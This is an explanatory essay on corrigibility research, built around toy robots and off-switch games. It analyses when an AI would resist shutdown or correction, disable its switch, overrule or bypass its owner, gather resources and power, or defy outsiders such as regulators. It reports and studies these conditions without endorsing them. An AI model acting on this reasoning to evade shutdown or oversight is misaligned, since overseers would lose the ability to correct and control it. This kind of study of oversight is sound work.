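Like the assistant that switched from tea to coffee, the robot with the papers has a fixed aim of doing what the owner wants and an estimate of what that is. A correction changes only the estimate, so the robot's drive to preserve its goal gives it no reason to resist. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a machine that must pursue people's objectives without being certain what they are becomes coupled to those people, because it depends on them to find out what to do.

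The robot does have reason to keep its estimate of the owner's wishes accurate. It would defend itself against a virus that rewrote the estimate at random, as it would against the cat on the switch. An engineer's edit might be more like the owner pressing the switch. The robot would welcome the edit if it thought the engineer was passing on something true about what the owner wants.

An AI that isn't sure what people want has an extra reason to collect resources that are useful for many purposes, such as money and computing power. For example, a robot might have sold some old furniture with its owner's permission, without knowing whether the owner would rather spend the money on shelves or a holiday. If both are equally likely, and the right purchase is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, buying something now is worth 5 on average. Keeping the money until the owner decides is worth 10. People worry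 about AIs with fixed goals collecting these same kinds of resources.

An AI whose goal is to serve its owner's goals would gather resources for the owner to use. If the owner spent the cleaning budget on a holiday, a robot that wanted only tidy rooms would count that as a loss, while a robot with this goal would count it as a good use of the money. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, listing what a corrigible AI should help a person do, includes acquiring resources and remaining "in effective control of them". Helping someone acquire resources doesn't guarantee that they stay in control of them. Plenty of people would happily leave their savings with a manager who always got better returns than they did, and an AI that served such a person might end up controlling nearly everything they owned, with their full approval.

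The drive for knowledge changes most. A coffee robot that expects interference has reason to study its owner's habits, at least to learn when nobody is watching the switch. The robot with the papers has reason to learn which papers its owner rereads. It would give up as much as 6 to find out how much the owner values the box, and it could ask, look for dates on the envelopes or read the owner's diary. The diary might settle the question. But Good's theorem covers only learning that has no downside, and most people would mind a robot reading their diary. The robot will take that into account only if it knows how its owner feels about privacy.

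Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes learning doesn't change the agent's utilities, but a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants. Rob might then have an incentive to make Alice easier to please. Christiano's list includes helping people clarify their preferences, and it isn't obvious how an AI that is very good at this would avoid shaping them.

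### Are instrumental goals friendlier than final ones?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in January 2025 that agents naturally take care not to damage other things when they pursue instrumental goals, and that the trouble comes from final goals. In their first example, a baker cares only about making one chocolate cake. Once the cake is out of the oven, the baker doesn't mind if the oven melts. But when fetching more cocoa for the cake, the baker takes care not to smash the eggs, because the cake needs those too. Getting cocoa is only a step towards the cake, so it comes with unstated limits on damaging the other steps.

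The second example is a chef whose final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, where the cake is one order among many. The chef doesn't know what customers will want tomorrow, so he or she avoids wasting ingredients and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Nearly every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. The chef leaves these free for the others instead of grabbing them all, as a baker obsessed with a single cake would, and might wipe down a counter that somebody else is about to use.

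Wentworth and Lorell then suggest doing without the final goal. An AI could treat everything it does as a subgoal and avoid interfering with the subgoals most other agents share. They hope that it would be predictable and open about its plans, and would rarely obstruct people, whatever their goals. This is a research idea and not yet a design. They do not formally define an instrumental goal, and one experiment they propose is to train a system to work alongside copies of itself and see what happens.

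Critics doubted that considerate behaviour would survive without a final goal behind it. One predicted that such an AI would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these help with almost anything. The reply was that it would build them only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave them available for others to use. That still requires the AI to take those agents' plans into account, and it might not do so for everyone, just as chefs who are careful with each other's eggs don't keep the kitchen comfortable for cockroaches.

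Another objection is that in a war or a police operation, each side's plan may be to wreck the other's, so an AI can't avoid interfering with at least one of them. An AI powerful enough to get its way despite opposition also wouldn't need to accommodate anybody. Even among colleagues, subgoals sometimes have to give way to the goal they share. For example, a restaurant that closes for a month to rebuild its kitchen stops every chef from cooking, but it may still be right to close. Finally, strict limits on side effects tend to be either easy to get round or so tight that an AI can hardly do anything. An AI that serves a particular person or group, called its principal, can stop and ask when it gets near a limit, but an AI with no final goal may have nobody to ask.

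The restaurant analogy fits colleagues best. The chef is considerate because everybody in the kitchen is working for the same restaurant, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that the same chef might not mind causing trouble for a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, everything an AI does to serve its owner is a step towards what the owner wants, so it has reason not to damage the owner's other plans. But it has no reason to avoid causing trouble for other people unless the owner would want it to.

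### Power, outsiders and the pointer itself

Power is still useful to an AI that seeks it for somebody else. An AI working for a shopkeeper who wants the shop to do as well as possible could buy out competitors, lobby the council and run thousands of copies of itself to watch prices. If the shopkeeper likes each of these plans, U is positive each time, and a rational shopkeeper lets them all go ahead. Theorem 1 still holds, but it doesn't rule out any of these plans, so any limit has to come from the shopkeeper's own values.

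The game also doesn't account for people who aren't playing. Suppose the papers belong to the owner's flatmate, who would lose 50 if the robot threw the papers out, while the owner would still gain 10 from the extra space. If the owner doesn't care about the flatmate's loss, the owner will say yes and the robot will throw the papers out.

The flatmate might then try to switch the robot off. The flatmate's press could carry information about the owner, for instance if the flatmate knows that the owner would regret this tomorrow. If the robot thinks the press carries no such information, it has the same reason to cover the switch as it would if a cat might press it. The people who may need to stop an AI, such as its manufacturer, a regulator or the police, are often not the people it serves. An AI that never resisted its owner might resist all of them on the owner's behalf. Thorstad observes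 that an existential catastrophe would defeat many goals, including ones that involve human welfare. This offers some protection in the most extreme cases, since most owners would want the AI to stop too, but it doesn't help the flatmate.

The robot's final goal is to do what its owner wants, and it has the usual reasons to preserve that goal. It would resist a thief who tried to make it serve the thief instead, and most owners would be glad. It would normally let its owner change or replace the goal, because accepting the new goal would be doing what the owner wants.

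This fails when the robot has a faulty way of deciding what the owner wants. Suppose the designers gave it a rule that silence means consent. The owner notices that things keep disappearing and asks an engineer to remove the rule. Under that rule, the robot concludes that the owner wanted those things gone. It expects to be worth 7 to the owner as it is and only 4 after the change, because the new version would keep asking about things the owner had already agreed to. The designers made the robot uncertain about what the owner wants but not about the rule, so it is sure that the change would leave the owner worse off by 3 and that the request is a mistake. By Corollary 1, a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

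The first item on Christiano's list is help with finding out whether one has built the right AI and correcting any mistakes. The robot would help if the mistake was in its estimate, but might get in the way if the mistake was in its rule. Designers could make the robot uncertain about the rule, so that it would treat the owner's complaint as evidence that silence doesn't mean consent. But the robot would then need another rule for learning from complaints, and the designers could have got that one wrong too. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making the principal's power to guide and correct the AI its only objective, instead of expecting that power to follow from the AI's wish to serve.

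## When would the same agent disable its off switch?

The robot with the box of old papers waits for its owner because the owner never gives the wrong answer. Real owners press switches by accident, misread labels and agree to things they later regret. The off-switch game also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant, that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the robot can't find out what the owner wants in any other way. Without these assumptions, a robot with the same goal can have a reason to bypass its owner.

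### An owner who makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is in the box. As before, there is a 70% chance that throwing out the papers is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Acting at once is still worth 1, so the robot waits if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. This seems reassuring, because the robot would wait even for an owner whose decisions are only slightly better than chance.

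But the threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If there is only a 1% chance that the papers are important, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 2%. It would not wait for an owner who is wrong 5% of the time, although the first robot would. In general, if the papers are important with probability p, the threshold is 2p/(1 + p), which shrinks towards zero as p does.

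Neth finds the same effect in Rob and Alice's hotel example. When Rob was 90% sure that Alice wanted the hotel, asking her was worth 40.5 and booking immediately was worth 40. But Rob might mishear her answer, or Alice might be lying, perhaps even to herself. If her answer misleads Rob with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob still has nothing to lose by hearing the answer. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. There is still about a 16% chance that she would in fact like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if so and lose only 5 on average if not. Booking is still worth about 2.8, so Rob would book it anyway. Good's theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover a promise to obey the answer, which deference requires.

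The error rate in these calculations is the robot's own estimate, so designers could try to keep control by making the robot believe that people never make mistakes. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that if the owner approves a plan with subtly harmful consequences, such a robot will take the approval as proof that the plan was good and draw false conclusions about what the owner values. Neth adds that an AI this naive about people would do badly at tasks like the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people are unlikely to use it for important work.

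### Theorem 2

A fixed error rate is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore studied a "noisily rational" owner, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here U is what the plan is worth to the owner, and β measures how noisy the owner's decisions are. When β is close to 0 the owner is rational, and when it is very large the owner's choice is close to random. If β is 10, the owner approves a plan worth 10 about 73% of the time and a plan worth 50 more than 99% of the time.

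They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The mean μ is the robot's best guess at U. A correction is a decision by the owner that overrides this guess, either pressing the switch when μ is positive or letting the robot go ahead when μ is negative. The second term, |μ| × Pr(correction), is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were independent of U.

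In the first term, dπ/dU is how much more likely the owner is to approve a plan when the plan gets slightly better. Its average, E[dπ/dU], is zero if the owner's answers have nothing to do with U, and larger if the owner is good at telling helpful plans from harmful ones. The theorem multiplies this by σ², which measures the robot's own doubt. (The printed proof sketch appears to swap the cases of positive and negative μ, but the theorem is correct.)

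For example, let both μ and β be 10. If σ is 2, the robot is fairly certain. The first term is then about 0.1 and the second about 2.7, so Δ is about −2.6 and the robot acts without asking. If σ is 20 and the owner is just as noisy as before, the terms are about 5.6 and 3.5, so Δ is about 2.1 and the robot waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so they think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a car that wrongly thought an adult passenger was as unreliable as a toddler would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation.

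### Which mistakes matter

Theorem 2 relies on the bell curve, and its worked cases rely on a particular formula for human error. Wängberg and colleagues allowed any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the owner decides correctly in each case. If acting is better than switching off, the robot acts without asking when

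P(good) × P(owner refuses | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(owner refuses | bad) × average loss

In other words, it bypasses an owner whose refusals would block more value than they protect. (The paper's Corollary 10 contains a slip that makes its condition impossible to meet, but this version follows from the proof of its main theorem.)

If the owner is equally likely to make either mistake, the threshold is again 46%. Suppose instead that a careless owner always lets the robot throw out junk and also lets it throw out 90% of important papers. The owner's refusals block no gains and prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6, so the robot waits. A hoarder never lets the robot throw out important papers but also refuses to part with 90% of the junk. These refusals block an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 and prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the robot throws the papers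 out without asking.

This is uncomfortable, because the hoarder is the better person to put in charge of an off switch meant to prevent disasters. The robot bypasses people for saying no too often, but never merely for saying yes too often. If it expected its plan to do harm, it might respond to a careless owner by switching itself off.

### Making the robot more uncertain or more obedient

Theorem 2 suggests that an easy way to make a robot defer is to keep it uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of this for a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows from market research how much customers' preferences vary, and each customer gives the robot a noisy hint about their own. Programming the robot to treat these hints as less reliable than they are strengthens its incentive to defer, but past a certain point it makes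 the robot less useful. The robot produces the most value when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

To see why, suppose one box holds junk and another holds important papers, and the robot may propose throwing out only one of them. It has a hint that identifies the junk 90% of the time.

- If it trusts the hint and asks a rational owner, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. It would have got 7 by acting alone, so its incentive to wait is 2.
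- If it ignores the hint, it has to choose a box at random. Asking is then worth 5, while acting alone is worth −5, so its best alternative is to switch itself off. Its incentive to wait is 5.

Ignoring the hint more than doubles the incentive but loses almost half the value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot loses more when it has more options. With ten boxes, only one of which is junk, a robot that ignores the hint gets 1 instead of 9. They conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

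Designers could instead build a robot that does whatever it is told, but that isn't obviously right either. A self-driving car should give way if its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives these examples and works out what people lose when a robot obeys blindly. In its model, a person orders a robot to take a particular action in each round, and some of the orders are poor. One robot obeys every order, while another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and takes the action that looks best on that estimate.

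They proved that a robot that makes the best possible use of this evidence does at least as well on average as the obedient robot in every round. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot that uses the evidence learns, it obeys less, and eventually it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. The robot can gain more by disobeying people with poor judgement, but the gain takes longer to achieve because their orders are also poor evidence.

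That result assumes the robot is right about what people might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a wrong list of the features of an action that could matter to the person. When the list had irrelevant extras, the robot was more obedient than it should have been but still outperformed the blindly obedient one. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders, an outcome Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". For example, if the list leaves out tax audits, the robot has no reason to value old receipts and may treat an order to keep them as a mistake.

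They found two ways to reduce the risk. The first is to have the robot assume the person has whichever preferences make the orders it has received most probable, ignoring its prior beliefs about those preferences. If the person is noisily rational, this robot follows the first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would. It behaves the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the person is. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property.

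The second is a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that had been the only order it received. If it often wouldn't have, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were. However, it can only detect gaps that show up during the trial, and a household robot might go years before anyone mentions a tax audit. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

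### When the robot knows something its owner doesn't

An AI can have reason to bypass even an owner who makes no mistakes, if each of them knows something that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code for deleting the files. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

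| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. The average value over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

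They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. When the assistant always asks, the user answers wrongly about legacy code every time, refusing it on version 1.0, where it works, and agreeing to it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. The user is perfectly rational but makes these mistakes because they don't know which code the assistant has.

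The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The user can then prevent the worst outcome and allow all the others, but only if the assistant asks about just the type of code that can cause it. Taking information away from the AI can also make it ask less often.

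The assistant can fix this by saying which code it has. The user can then choose correctly in all four original cases, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always ask. More generally, an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. Limited communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one message to those the AI can send takes it from always asking to almost never asking. Restricting what the human can say may also make the AI ask less often.

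In the best pair of strategies for the original game, when the AI asks, the user can infer that the code is modern. People may not make that inference, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who ignores what the AI's choice reveals. Giving this human more information could still make the AI defer less. It could even lower the payoff, which would give the AI a reason to prefer a less informed human.

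Garber and colleagues argue that the best strategies can still be a concern, even though by definition they give the human the highest payoff. The payoff in a model may leave out some of what people want, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it may still do something they would object to. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In one example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the floor operator can't see this. The plan is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so the plan looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would approve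 it.

In this model the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. The operator would approve the plan anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking and goes ahead with a plan it knows to be dangerous. The problem disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, because the operator then knows to stop the robot when it asks. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn to be more wary from the results of earlier plans or from the robot's earlier questions.

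### Repeated decisions and other sources of information

Even a question that takes little effort to answer becomes a burden if a robot asks it all day. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. A robot that takes the burden of asking into account will sometimes act without asking, though it may still stop when someone tells it to. Freedman and Gleave think it is unclear whether such a robot should count as corrigible.

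The robot has a more direct reason to ignore the switch when its task repeats. Suppose it has 100 boxes to go through, and the owner can reply only by letting it go ahead or switching it off. At the first box, the owner presses the switch. The robot concludes that these papers are important and leaves them alone. But the remaining 99 boxes are each worth 7 with the owner's help. Staying on is therefore worth 693 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot ignores the command to shut down.

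Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the plan but stay on. A rational owner would then press the switch only if nothing else the robot could do was worth doing, so the robot would have no reason to stay on. This works only if the robot trusts the owner not to press the switch by mistake. To make mistakes rarer, Freedman and Gleave suggest having the robot ask only about small, simple actions. One commenter objected that people may have no idea what even a small, simple action will lead to, such as sending a few bits over the internet.

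Freedman and Gleave also point out that many of these failures are fairly mild. The robot with 100 boxes ignores the switch, but it doesn't throw out the papers its owner wanted to keep. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That is less comforting for Rob, who books the hotel even after Alice says no. Neth imagines Rob having a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and being confident enough to go ahead without asking. One such failure could be irreversible, and Neth sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want.

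Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised another problem with their model. The owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and decide for itself. For example, suppose the owner makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the robot could find out for certain whether the papers matter by reading them, which would lower the utility by 0.5.

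- Waiting for the owner is worth 7 − 1.3 = 5.7.
- Reading the papers and leaving the switch alone is worth 7 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 5.8. The 0.7 is the expected loss from the owner stopping the robot by mistake when the papers are junk.
- Disabling the switch and then reading the papers is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5.

The robot therefore disables the switch, although it would have waited if its owner never made mistakes. It might also leave the switch alone if the owner minded losing control of the robot. A robot that knew this would subtract a penalty from the value of disabling the switch, and any penalty above 0.7 would change its decision. But the designers would then be relying on the robot to know how much its owner values having the final say.

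### Robots that would rather not know

All of these robots maximise expected utility and update their beliefs correctly. Neth questions both assumptions but grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems follow decision rules. Nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one. It multiplies each gain by a weight that depends on how likely it is to do at least as well as the better outcome. A cautious agent might use the square of that probability.

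Suppose the owner of the papers makes a mistake 30% of the time. If the robot waits, there is a 9% chance of −20, a 49% chance of 10, and otherwise it gets 0. The ordinary robot values this at 3.1 and waits. The cautious robot values it at

−20 + 20 × 0.91² + 10 × 0.49² ≈ −1.0

It therefore switches itself off instead of asking. This failure is safe here, but if doing nothing were the dangerous option, the same caution might make the robot act without asking.

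An agent can also prefer to avoid free information if it uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, or if it isn't sure it will interpret the information correctly. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works, so real systems will have to approximate it. An advanced AI would probably know that its updating is approximate. Neth argues that for any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, there is some situation in which the agent does better on average by refusing to learn.

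These arguments apply mainly to a robot that hears the owner's answer and then decides for itself. If the owner's decision takes effect directly and the owner never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the papers turn out to be, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid waiting. If the owner can make mistakes, a robot that must follow the answer may refuse to ask, and one that is free to ignore it may ask and then overrule the owner.

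One reply is that designers should avoid building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers it a significant drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and may want their AI systems to be too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that safety depends on some departures from the standard theory, including preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities that allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.

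Neth sees a general dilemma in trying to prove that AI systems will be safe. Strong assumptions about an agent allow interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions cover more systems but allow much weaker guarantees. Neth accepts that some assumptions in between may be "just right", but doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI systems to find them.

One referee of Neth's paper objected that a robot shouldn't always defer if it isn't sure it will learn what its owner really wants. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the robot starts with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's essay similarly argued that human mistakes do little damage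 if the robot knows exactly what kinds of mistakes people make, and that the real danger is a robot with the wrong model of people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which programmers' errors in the robot's model remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

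## Does the AI still defer once it has learned all it can?

One of the robots with the box of papers disabled its switch because it could find out for itself what the papers were and didn't want its owner to stop it by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI could avoid shutdown even if its owner never made mistakes, as long as it expected to learn what the owner wants. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI is fully updated when it has used all the evidence it can get about people's goals. It then resembles an AI that knows everything the human knows, which Garber and colleagues proved never needs to defer. More worryingly, an AI that expects to reach this point may already have a reason to resist shutdown.

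### Learning first and building later

Suppose an owner tells a robot to convert a spare room. The robot thinks the owner wants a study, a nursery or a workshop, and gives each a probability of 1/3. These are three candidate utility functions, and no single design scores well on all of them. The owner knows which one is right. On that one, the robot's options have these values:

| What the robot does | Value to the owner |
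|---|---|
| Picks a room at random and builds it | 100 if right, 0 if wrong, so 33 on average |
| Builds a compromise with a desk, a cot and a workbench | 40 |
| Lets the owner switch it off and do the work alone | 60 |
| Stays on, learns which room the owner wants, then builds it | 100 |

Without the last option, the robot would let the owner switch it off. The owner is a slow and clumsy builder but will build the right room, which is worth 60, while the robot's best guess is worth 40. Suppose the robot starts on the study and sees the owner reach for the switch. It infers that the study is wrong, which leaves the nursery and the workshop at 50% each. Guessing is now worth 50, still less than 60. With a hundred equally likely rooms, guessing would be worth 1, and the owner's work would still be worth 60. The owner can therefore be much less capable than the robot and still be worth deferring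 to.

The last option changes the answer because a robot that keeps the owner away from the switch can ask questions, watch what the owner buys and then build the right room. The right room is worth 100, so the robot gains 40 by staying on.

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because its plan might be good or bad for the owner. Here the plan is to stay on and learn, and it beats shutdown by 40 whichever of the three rooms the owner wants. The robot is therefore certain that its plan is better than shutdown, even though it doesn't know the right room. It bypasses the owner if there is even a 1% chance that the owner will press the switch by mistake.

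The prospect of no longer deferring can affect what the robot does before it has finished learning. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect them to shift in a particular direction. Yudkowsky argues that if people can predict that an AI will end up wanting to run things without them, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too and will act on it now.

Stuart Russell disputed this in the exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He argued that the off-switch game also applies to the plan "do nothing and keep observing". If the AI uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line while observing, it can't be sure that people would allow this, so it has reason to let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell didn't see the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen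 well before it is absolutely certain. He argued that the AI can foresee that moment and will defend itself in advance so that it can act once it stops exploring.

Russell's answer works if the robot doubts whether it should stay on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that staying on would be 200 worse than shutdown, perhaps because the robot is overloading the wiring, and a 90% chance that it would be 40 better. Ignoring the owner is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, while letting a rational owner decide is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, because the owner would shut the robot down in the bad case. But the answer doesn't help if every possibility the robot considers favours staying on.

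The value of 60 may also be too low. One commenter on Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that people who switch off an AI would probably repair and restart it, or use another AI, rather than carry on alone. If the room robot trusted the repair enough to expect its successor to achieve 98, it would gain only 2 by resisting, and even a small risk of damage in a struggle would make resisting a bad idea.

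### When the real goal isn't on the list

If the owner does want one of the three rooms, the robot's resistance causes little harm. The owner loses control of the robot but gets a room worth 100 instead of 60. A commenter on the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* described an AI like this as "aligned but not corrigible". Yudkowsky calls it an aligned sovereign, meaning an AI that acts on its own authority and does what people would want.

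The right goal must be on the robot's list, and the robot must also be able to learn it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied a block-building robot that had both shapes on its list. If it started out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong one, nothing the person did could stop it from building that shape.

Now suppose the owner wants none of the three rooms. The room belonged to the owner's late mother, and the owner wants it restored to how it looked when she lived there. The robot gives this fourth utility function a probability of zero.

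| What happens | Value if the owner wants one of the three rooms | Value if the owner wants the room restored |
|---|---|---|
| The robot builds a compromise | 40 | 0 |
| The owner switches the robot off and works alone | 60 | 60 |
| The robot stays on, learns all it can and builds | 100 | 0 |

The robot decides using only the middle column, so it still expects to gain 40 by staying on, when in fact the owner loses 60. An off switch is meant for this situation, but the robot has the same reason to avoid being switched off as it did when it was right.

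More evidence doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose the robot expects the owner to protest 95% of the time if it starts on a wrong room, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it starts on the right one. It starts on each of the three rooms in turn, and the owner protests every time. If the study is the right room, the probability of three protests is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. The probability is the same if the right room is the nursery or the workshop, so the robot still gives each room a 1/3 chance of being the right one, even though the owner has rejected every room on the list.

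If the robot had given the fourth possibility even a 1% chance, the three protests would have raised it to about 16%, and three more would have raised it to about 78%. Russell's main objection to Yudkowsky's example was therefore that it relies on a badly designed prior (the probabilities the AI starts with). In Alexander's version, the AI is sure that people want the universe filled with office supplies and is only trying to learn which kind and colour. Russell replied that an AI could be this certain of something so wrong only if someone gave it a prior that ruled everything else out.

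Russell added that a prior can exclude what people really want and still be good enough, such as when it includes something so close that an AI maximising it would achieve 99.9% of the best possible result. In the example, the robot's final plan would then be worth 99.9 to the owner, still much better than 60. Yudkowsky expects the plan to be worth roughly 0, because he thinks any rule people can state today would settle on an average far from human values, and maximising that average would destroy everything people care about.

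In the example, whether resistance is harmful depends on whether the plan falls above or below 60. A utility function can describe the owner's preferences almost correctly and still lead to a plan well below 60. For example, a function that captures everything the owner likes about rooms but leaves out the owner's mother would lead the robot to gut the room.

Another reply is that a good reasoner should notice when its list of possibilities has failed. After seven rounds of protests like the ones above, the room robot would have to believe that something with less than a one-in-a-billion chance had happened. One participant in the online debate argues that it should then suspect that a possibility is missing and think of new ones. On this view, the AI stops deferring to people only if they make too many unreasonable demands, and a rational AI cannot let them change their minds for ever.

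This would help, but it relies on the robot treating the owner's mistakes as independent. A robot that thought its owner hated building work would find the protests unsurprising. Standard probability theory also doesn't explain how to add a possibility that the robot's model left out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists this kind of model revision as an open problem.

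### Could the AI simply stay uncertain?

Giving the AI a question it can never answer would not keep it deferring, because an AI that can learn nothing more acts as if its utility function were fixed, like the tea-making assistant after the person has left. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose true utility function depends on how a coin landed in a sealed box that explosives have since destroyed. The agent is as uncertain as possible, but has no more reason to accept correction than the coffee robot. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* proposes measuring how far the agent expects its beliefs to move, rather than how uncertain it is. It uses the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, between the agent's later beliefs and its present ones. This is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits,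 for the room robot, which expects to learn which of three equally likely rooms is right, and zero for the agent with the destroyed box. According to the post, the measure also falls towards zero fairly quickly as an agent acts and learns.

Designers face a dilemma. The room robot valued shutdown at 60 only because it expected the owner to build the right room, and that expectation also gives it a way to learn which room is right. Designers could remove this way of learning by making the robot believe that the owner is equally likely to build any of the three rooms, regardless of which one the owner wants. But shutdown would then be worth only 60/3 = 20, so the robot would build the compromise worth 40 instead.

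Designers could also try to have the owner do something that reveals nothing because it is fairly good on all three candidates. But if the robot builds better than the owner, it could probably do that better too. Yudkowsky concludes that the beliefs that make an AI defer to people also let it learn from them until it no longer needs them.

Yudkowsky suggests researching an AI that can believe its reasoning about values is flawed in a way that more evidence won't fix. When people tried to switch it off, it would conclude that even its fully updated view would be worse than theirs. It's hard to explain why the AI wouldn't take this into account, correct its view and carry on.

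Yudkowsky compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Someone must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told them that either choice will be fatal. Taking the warning into account doesn't help them survive. Some unusual decision theories can represent this situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would lead an AI to accept shutdown.

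### Carey's faulty robots

Besides giving the robot a wrong list of goals, a programmer can make mistakes elsewhere in its model. Carey built a series of small games to test the effects of such mistakes, basing them on the model that Milli and colleagues used to study obedience.

In every game, the human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot is uncertain about θ but does not account for the chance that its formula is wrong.

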